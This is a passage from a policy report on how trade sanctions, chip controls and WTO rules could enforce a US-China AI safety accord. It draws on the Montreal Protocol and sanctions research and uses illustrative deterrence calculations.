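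The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that preventing misuse was one of its aims, AsiaOne reported. If the draft rules take effect, Beijing will have a legal way to stop a Chinese laboratory from transferring a dangerous model abroad, which it could use to carry out a promise in a safety accord. It could also use this power to keep a commercial advantage or to retaliate against American chip controls, and foreign governments would have difficulty telling why it had blocked a transfer.

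The American and Chinese approaches treat remote use in nearly opposite ways. Since November the United States has restricted chips for data centres that let Chinese companies use the chips remotely, while China would restrict the transfer of models but leave remote use open. A negotiator could ask both governments to publish the safety grounds on which they refuse a licence. Both could keep their other controls, and outsiders could begin to tell which decisions were about danger and which were about rivalry.

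### Europe between two suppliers

The EU has one supplier that both the United States and China need, the Dutch company ASML. It has never had permission to deliver its most advanced chip-printing machines to China. Under American pressure, the Dutch government also restricted exports of some of ASML's older machines from September 2023 and of more a year later. China still accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, so these decisions were costly. Some American senators want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits, ABC News reported.

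Europe depends heavily on the United States and China for almost everything else in AI. Blockmans (2026), in *Tech tightrope. Elements for a positive transatlantic agenda*, describes American and Chinese dominance in frontier AI, cloud computing, digital platforms and chips. The EU gets about 98 percent of its rare-earth magnets from China. In its 2025 trade deal with the United States, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

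The dispute over Nexperia showed how exposed Europe is to trade pressure. The company, which makes simple chips for cars and other products, has its headquarters in the Netherlands but a Chinese owner, and it packages most of its chips at a factory in Dongguan, China. When the Dutch government took control of important company decisions in September 2025, China blocked exports from that factory, and carmakers warned that they would have to stop production. Exports resumed after Trump and Xi reached a truce, so two governments outside the EU settled much of a problem that threatened European factories.

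The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, is meant for such situations. It defines coercion as the use or threat of trade or investment measures to force a choice on the EU or a member state. The Commission has up to four months to investigate. The member states then decide by qualified majority (at least 15 of the 27, with at least 65 percent of the EU's population) whether coercion took place. If talks fail, the Commission can impose tariffs, limit services and investment, or exclude companies from public contracts.

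The EU does not appear to have used the law so far, though it has had opportunities. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. That December, his trade office named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in the United States, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral AI. Some member states fear that using the law would bring worse retaliation, and its procedure can take most of a year. Supporters reply that it works best as a deterrent. But it probably won't deter Washington much if governments hesitate to use it even under open threats, and the AI Act could be among the rules the law has to protect.

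### The nine-government pact

In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that the United States and eight partners had agreed to protect AI technologies and supply chains from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The US State Department's list of signatories includes nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The newspaper's list omitted Singapore.

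The EU was not among the ten original signatories of the AI supply chain security declaration. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) ("United States and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration, EU prepares to follow") cited the Financial Times as expecting the European Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign within days. They do not appear to have done so by early December, since Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published on 3 December, named only the original ten.

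Some confusion arises because the EU belongs to Pax Silica, the wider American-led group behind the pact. The Commission signed the group's founding declaration for the EU in June, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026), but the November text, the San Francisco Declaration, is a separate document. Before that text was signed, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to its vague definitions, its use of the word "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to make their own rules. In June, France had called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe", the Chinese paper Global Times reported in Tao (2026), *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*.

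The signatories promise to guard sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, including ports and power supplies, and to set up five working groups. They have not agreed on a common list of controlled goods or binding export limits. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the group while acknowledging complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

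The pact is therefore not a safety accord, although its members could help to enforce one. Together they make many of the world's advanced chips and much of the equipment and materials needed to produce them. If the members agreed to withhold these supplies from a government that had secretly trained a dangerous model, it would struggle to find replacements. But the group exists partly to reduce dependence on China, so Beijing would be unlikely to accept its members as neutral judges of a breach.

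### What a century of sanctions suggests

Economists and political scientists have argued for decades about how often such pressure works. In the best-known collection of cases, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. By that measure, sanctions succeeded in 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or about 35 percent. The rate was nearly the same in a later edition with about 200 cases.

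In a 1997 article, Robert Pape reexamined the 40 successes and accepted only five, which lowered the success rate to about 4 percent. Of the other 35, he argued, 18 were decided by force, eight ended without the target giving in, six were ordinary trade disputes and three were too unclear to judge. Elliott replied that Pape demanded too much by dismissing cases in which sanctions and force worked together. They disagree mostly about definitions, but Pape's narrower test is closer to what an AI accord would need, because negotiators want a penalty that works without a war.

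Success rates also varied widely by goal. In the later edition, sanctions succeeded about half the time when the sanctioning government wanted a modest change of policy, and in about three cases in ten when it wanted to weaken an opponent's military power. A demand to report an accident or admit inspectors resembles a modest policy change, but Beijing and Washington would see a demand to give up their most capable models as much closer to an attempt to weaken their military power.

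Sanctions may look less effective than they are if researchers count only those that governments imposed. Daniel Drezner argued in 2003 that many targets give in when they hear the threat, so these successes never enter the data. Other researchers have since built a dataset of more than 1,400 cases from 1945 to 2005 that includes threats. A threat is most useful if the target knows exactly what would trigger the penalty, which is a reason to write the penalty into an accord.

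Drezner's earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), gives less reason for optimism about these two countries. He argued that governments are quickest to sanction their rivals but get the smallest concessions from them. Rivals expect more conflict, so they fear more than allies do that giving way now will weaken them later and invite further demands. The chip controls fit this pattern fairly well. The Dutch government changed its export rules under American pressure, while China invested more in its own chips.

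### A penalty needs something to take away

Controls that already apply are difficult to use as a punishment. A government thinking of breaking an accord would compare its gain with what it could expect to lose:

chance of being caught × (value of trade while complying − value of trade after a breach) > gain from the breach

The penalty deters a breach only if the expected loss is larger than the gain from the breach. Suppose inspectors have a 60 percent chance of catching a secret training run, and China would lose access to chips worth $20 billion to it if caught. The expected loss is $12 billion, enough to deter a breach worth less than that. If the United States withholds the same chips whether or not China complies, China loses nothing more by breaching the accord, and the penalty would not deter it even if inspectors caught every breach.

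To create that difference, the United States would have to reward China for complying. Licences for H200s could depend on whether Chinese laboratories report incidents and accept agreed tests. Many American officials would object that this would help a rival build the systems they fear, and that nobody can take a chip back once it is in a Chinese data centre. Selling the chips in small batches would reduce the risk. Renting out computing power located outside China would reduce it further, because the owner can cut off a customer within minutes, although the customer would keep any model it had already trained. The November restrictions make such rentals harder to offer.

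Beijing would also need to believe that the reward would last. The United States banned H20 sales to China and allowed them again within about three months, and members of Congress want the power to review chip licences. China may also value American chips less than its officials' complaints suggest, since it discouraged companies from buying the H20. Lower tariffs might be a better reward because they would add little to China's computing power, American officials could raise them again after a breach, and the two governments already have a framework for negotiating them. China could in turn offer American manufacturers multi-year rare-earth licences and suspend them if an American laboratory broke the rules.

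## What trade sanctions written into an AI accord would involve

The closest precedent for trade sanctions in an AI accord is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose members stopped trading certain chemicals with countries that stayed outside it. A 2023 proposal would do much the same with AI. Such sanctions could put real pressure on a small state, but they would probably not stop the United States or China from breaking a limit that kept it from gaining a decisive lead.

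### How the Montreal Protocol used trade

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits its members to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. CFCs do the same damage wherever they are released, so manufacturers could have undone the members' work by moving to a country outside the treaty. The trade clause, set out in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, required members to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in January 1990 and to stop exporting to them in January 1993. A non-member could avoid the bans by providing data to show that it kept to the same limits. A similar exemption in an AI accord would suit a government that accepted the safety rules but disliked the organisation behind them.

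Members later banned imports of six kinds of product that contained the chemicals, including refrigerators and car air conditioners, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). They also gave developing countries that used little of the chemicals about ten extra years to comply, and a Multilateral Fund paid the added cost of switching to substitutes. The fund started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover India and China. A drawback of the extra time was that China's consumption of CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals, nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994.

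The members can also tighten the schedule for a chemical that the treaty already covers, and the change binds everyone six months later without new ratification. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) counts flexibility, equity and accountability among the reasons for the treaty's success. This adjustment procedure would be a good model for updating a compute threshold.

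The Montreal Protocol's trade bans put pressure on countries to join, but they did little about members that cheated. In 1997 the members rejected a proposal to stop trading controlled chemicals with any member that failed to set up an import and export licensing system. An AI accord would have to punish cheating members as well as outsiders, and the Protocol is a much weaker precedent for punishing members.

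### Why countries joined

South Korea, which joined the treaty in 1992, is the best example of a country that responded to the trade threat. It could probably have made all the CFCs it needed, and it expected substitutes to cost far more than the fund would pay. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the treaty's rules put its access to the American and European markets at risk.

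China and India made it clear that they would join the Montreal Protocol only if rich countries gave enough aid, and membership grew quickly once there was a fund to provide it. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, attributes the treaty's success to the fund and to rules on sharing substitute technologies.

Researchers disagree about how much the trade bans mattered overall. Brack concluded in a 1996 study that they helped significantly to attract members. In *Why Cooperate?*, Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) tested whether countries' decisions to ratify depended on one another, and found little evidence that countries followed their largest trading partners. South Korea may therefore have been unusual, although a country could also fear losing access to all the members' markets without copying any one partner.

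Trade threats work best once many countries have joined a treaty. Suppose a country saves $10 billion by staying out and loses $2 billion in trade for every member that refuses to trade with it. With four members, staying out costs $8 billion and is still worthwhile. With six, it costs $12 billion, so the country joins, and the next country then has more to lose by staying out. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a shared problem produces, at best, a coordination game like this one, in which each country's best choice depends on what the others do. An AI accord without the American or the Chinese market might never impose large enough trade losses to make other countries join.

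The ozone treaty also required governments to give up much less than an AI accord would. American companies were selling about $500 million worth of CFCs a year in 1987, and DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1986 that substitutes could be ready within five years. No government thought CFCs would decide a war. A frontier model has no safe substitute that would give a government the same advantage.

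### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would audit governments. It would certify countries whose laws met common safety standards and whose regulators could enforce them. The standards might require licences for training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that carry them out, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.

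Certified countries would refuse goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries. They would also stop selling those countries advanced chips and other things needed to build AI. To keep its own certificate, each country would have to write these bans into its law. This requirement is clever because governments usually hope that somebody else will bear the cost of punishing a violator, and here the bans would take effect unless a government acted to stop them. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could unravel if one of a few key markets left.

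Aviation already works roughly like this. The UN agency that sets its standards also audits how well countries oversee their airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can restrict airlines from countries that fall short. After the FAA downgraded Mexico's rating in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023.

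Under the plan, each leading AI country would inspect its own laboratories. This would protect commercial secrets but require rivals to trust each other's regulators. The plan also leaves out military AI, so a country could keep its certificate regardless of what its armed forces built.

Some evidence suggests that trade provisions help. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties linked to trade were much more likely to have their intended effects. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examined 647 environmental agreements and found more amendments among those that restrict economic activity. But governments may accept such provisions mainly where they already agree, which would make the provisions look more effective than they are.

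### A car at the border

Suppose China is uncertified and a South Korean company ships a car to Germany. Uncertified AI could have played a part in it in three ways:

- The car's voice assistant runs on a Chinese model.
- An engineer used a Chinese model to write the braking software.
- A supplier in Thailand used one to design a bracket.

A German inspector could probably find the voice assistant, because the model is in the car or on a server that the car contacts. The braking software and the metal bracket would be harder to trace to a particular model, because a person or another model could have produced the same code or the same part.

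The Montreal Protocol's members faced the same problem with electronics that manufacturers had cleaned with CFCs. The finished goods contained no CFCs, and laboratories could not detect their earlier use. In 1993, the members found in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that a ban on such goods was "not feasible". Their experts had concluded that the cost of detection greatly outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer.

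Germany could rely on paperwork instead. In forestry, auditors certify every company that handles a batch of wood, from the forest to the shop, but a car has far more suppliers. If 200 companies contributed to a car and each had a 1 percent chance of using uncertified AI without saying so, the chance that none did would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. Most cars would therefore break the rule, and almost no one could prove which ones did.

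Negotiators would also have to decide how far back in a model's development the rule applies. If the United States were certified and China were not, for example, an American model trained partly on a Chinese model's output would still get some of its ability from an uncertified country.

A narrower ban would cover only AI services, products that contain an AI model, and chips. Governments could enforce most of it, though not against copies of open models that people have already downloaded. But China earns much more from exporting cars, machines and electronics than from exporting AI, so the narrower ban would hurt it less. A ban on all Chinese cars would hurt China and be easy to enforce, but it would have little to do with AI and would be harder to defend in law.

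### What trade law would allow

The United States, the EU and China all belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which lets its members challenge one another's trade restrictions. Certification would conflict with two of the WTO's basic rules for goods. A member that admits a product from one country must generally admit the same kind of product from every other member on equal terms, and members may not normally ban imports or exports. Two identical cars probably count as the same kind of product even if different AI systems helped to design them. Governments would therefore need an exception to these rules.

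The general exceptions allow measures necessary to protect human life or health. Judges consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and restricts trade, and whether a milder measure would work. Trager and colleagues expect certification to pass this test if it reduces AI risks effectively. That seems plausible for a ban on a dangerous model or on chips that could train one. It is less convincing for the car, because keeping a bracket out of Germany would make people safer only by putting pressure on Beijing.

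A government also may not use these exceptions to discriminate arbitrarily or as a disguised way to protect its own industry. In 1998 WTO judges rejected an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to use a device that lets turtles escape. They accepted the aim but objected that the United States had insisted on its own method and had negotiated seriously with only some of the countries affected. In 2001 they approved a revised ban that allowed for equally effective foreign programmes. An AI accord would be easier to defend under WTO rules if any country could apply for certification and meet the standards in its own way.

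A separate security exception allows a government to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security, but only in certain situations, such as war or another emergency in international relations. The United States argues that no judge may review a government's decision to invoke the exception, but WTO panels disagree.

| Dispute | Ruling | Likely meaning for an AI accord |
|---|---|---|
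| Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods in transit (2019) | The panel reviewed the facts, found an emergency and accepted the limits | Governments have wide discretion in a real crisis |
| Saudi Arabia's treatment of a Qatari broadcaster (2020) | There was an emergency, but failing to prosecute piracy had no plausible link to security | A sanction must have some connection to the threat |
| American steel and aluminium tariffs (2022) | The panels found no emergency serious enough | Ordinary rivalry is not sufficient |

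Secretly training a dangerous model might count as an emergency, but reporting an accident late almost certainly would not. Sanctions that carried out a binding Security Council decision would have their own legal protection, but the United States or China could veto the decision.

AI often crosses borders as an online service, and WTO law on services depends partly on what each government has promised for each type of service. Many of those promises date from the 1990s. In 2005 WTO judges held that an American promise on "recreational services" covered online gambling, so governments may already have opened their markets to some AI services. The services agreement has its own exceptions for safety and security.

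Even a clear ruling might have no effect. The United States has blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses can therefore keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it, as the United States did after the steel rulings. The EU and China have joined a substitute appeals system, so a dispute between them could still end in a final decision, but a dispute with the United States could do so only if the United States agreed.

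The parties to an accord could ask the other WTO members for a waiver. The Kimberley Process is a good precedent. Its participants trade rough diamonds only with one another so that rebel groups cannot sell theirs, and the WTO granted it a waiver in 2003. But members normally decide by consensus, so China or the United States could probably block a waiver aimed at it.

### When a sanction deters

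The earlier calculation for chip sales assumed that punishment always follows detection. In practice governments often hesitate, so the sum needs one more term. Sanctions deter a breach if:

p × q × S > G

Here p is the chance that others detect the breach, q is the chance that they then impose sanctions, S is what the sanctions would cost the violator, and G is what the violator gains by cheating. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.5, S must be more than G ÷ 0.3 to deter cheating. The gains below are invented for illustration.

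| Breach | Gain from cheating | Sanctions needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding an embarrassing AI accident | $1 billion | More than $3.3 billion |
| Skipping costly safety tests | $10 billion | More than $33 billion |
| Training a secret model with a one-in-ten chance of a $2 trillion lead | $200 billion | More than $667 billion |
| Training one certain to bring that lead | $2 trillion | More than $6.7 trillion |

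Governments could plausibly threaten losses as large as those in the first two rows. The loss in the third row is larger than the value of China's yearly exports to the United States, and the loss in the fourth is about a third of China's annual output. Even with perfect inspectors and fully determined allies, the sanctions would have to cost more than $2 trillion. A government that thought its survival depended on the lead might accept almost any loss.

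The sum looks better if inspectors catch the breach early enough to stop it. The violator then keeps its gain only when nobody notices, and the condition becomes:

p × q × S > (1 − p) × G

For a gain of $200 billion, the sanctions needed fall from $667 billion to $267 billion. If p rises to 0.9, they fall to $44 billion. Early detection can therefore deter violations better than harsher penalties, provided the violator really stops. For now, p is hard to estimate because many methods for checking compliance are unproven.

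### A small state, China and the United States

The same calculation gives very different results for different countries. These figures are also invented, and the small state earns money by hosting a forbidden training run for a foreign company.

| | Small state | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection (p) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Chance of sanctions (q) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
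| Cost of sanctions (S) | $20 billion | $500 billion | $400 billion |
| Expected penalty (p × q × S) | $10.8 billion | $150 billion | $28 billion |
| Gain from cheating (G) | $5 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Deterred? | Yes | No | No |

A small state usually has to import its chips and has few ways to retaliate, so other governments can punish it with little harm to themselves. Certification could therefore be quite effective against countries that tried to attract laboratories with lax rules, although the foreign companies that ran those laboratories could look for another host. It would be less effective against North Korea, which has little trade left to lose.

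China could find other buyers for some of its exports and retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. Russia's experience suggests how much a large economy can endure. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the EU and their partners froze roughly $300 billion of Russian reserves and cut off much of the country's trade, but Russia continued the war. China's economy is several times as large as Russia's, and many more countries depend on it. Sanctions could still change Beijing's mind about a smaller matter, such as whether to report an accident.

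The United States would be the hardest to punish, mainly because few governments would try. It has given way when the stakes were modest. In December 2003 President Bush dropped tariffs on steel after the EU, backed by a WTO ruling, threatened about $2.2 billion in countermeasures. Small countries have had less success. Antigua won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling and later got permission to suspend American intellectual property rights worth $21 million a year, but the United States kept the restrictions. An AI dispute would also involve chips and cloud services that Europe buys from American companies, and Washington has already threatened to retaliate against foreign tax rules.

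The biggest political obstacle to including sanctions may be that the United States is unlikely to face them. China has little reason to sign an accord whose penalties would in practice fall only on China and small states.

### Who pays and who decides

Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them. Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found that American buyers bore almost the entire cost of the American tariffs of 2018. An import ban could cost more, because companies would have to replace the goods. A ban on Chinese AI would affect businesses in certified countries. In October 2025 the head of Airbnb said that his company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model.

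Companies in poorer countries could suffer most. A software company in Nairobi might use a free Chinese model because it cannot afford an American one, and then lose its European customers over a dispute that did not involve Kenya. A fair accord would give such companies time and money to switch, as the Multilateral Fund did for users of CFCs. Bans also lead to smuggling. The OECD cited an estimate that 20,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals were traded illegally each year.

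Some governments would use the rules to protect their own industries. European carmakers that are losing sales to Chinese rivals would have a strong reason to demand strict proof of where a car's AI came from. Governments could limit this abuse by holding domestic cars to the same standard and by letting each ban expire on a set date unless new evidence supports it.

The parties would also need someone to decide whether one of them had broken the accord. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. But that would make the United States and China judges in their own cases. WTO members solved a similar problem by agreeing that a panel's ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject it. Neither the United States nor China is likely to give an AI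 panel that much power.

A simpler approach is to punish conduct that needs no interpretation, such as a government's refusal to let inspectors in. An expert panel can easily establish that this happened, even if it never finds out what a hidden data centre was doing. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat such a refusal as a violation in its own right.

False accusations would weaken deterrence as well as cause injustice. If a country that complies still has a 10 percent chance of a guilty verdict, cheating raises its risk only from 10 to 60 percent. The effective value of p is then 0.5 rather than 0.6, so the sanctions have to be a fifth larger to deter cheating equally well.

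### Alternatives to trade sanctions

**A graduated response** starts with questions and help, and becomes harsher only if a country does not cooperate. The Montreal Protocol has a ten-member committee that looks into failures to comply, seeks a friendly solution and reports to all the parties. The parties can then arrange aid, issue a caution or, arguably, suspend a member. In the 1990s, Russia admitted that it could not meet its deadlines for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals. The parties recommended financial help, and Russia restricted its exports of the chemicals. It closed its CFC factories at the end of 2000 with money from foreign donors.

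In a later case, scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising for several years, and measurements in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese authorities raided factories, and emissions soon fell sharply without any trade sanctions. This worked because the gas drifted to foreign instruments and the Chinese government had little to gain from protecting the producers. A secret AI training run releases no such gas for other countries to detect, and the government might itself be responsible for the run.

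**Suspended benefits** are benefits that members receive for complying and lose if they stop. *Earth stewardship* (2022) describes a climate club proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, whose members would give one another trade advantages that outsiders lacked. Besides the conditional chip licences discussed earlier, an AI accord could offer members access to shared computing power or safety research. Baker and colleagues argue that if inspectors could verify how buyers used exported chips, American companies could sell more of them without compromising the security aims of the current controls. Suspending a benefit is usually easier to defend in law than imposing a new ban, and the government that grants the benefit can suspend it alone. But losing the benefit may matter little to a country that is about to gain a large lead in AI.

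**Reciprocal withdrawal** means that when one side breaks a limit, the other stops observing it too. The United States did this in 2019, when it left the INF Treaty over Russia's alleged violation. For an AI limit, this threat is more credible than trade sanctions because the injured side would want to resume training anyway and could do so alone. The threat also grows with the temptation to cheat, because a violator with a more valuable lead loses more when its rival starts to catch up.

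If one country answered a violation by exceeding the limit itself, both would be training the models that the accord was meant to prevent, and the violator would keep its head start. The parties could reduce the damage by agreeing in advance on a proportionate response. For example, if China secretly trained a model with three times the permitted computation, the United States could train one of the same size under the same safety tests. The old limit would then apply to both again.
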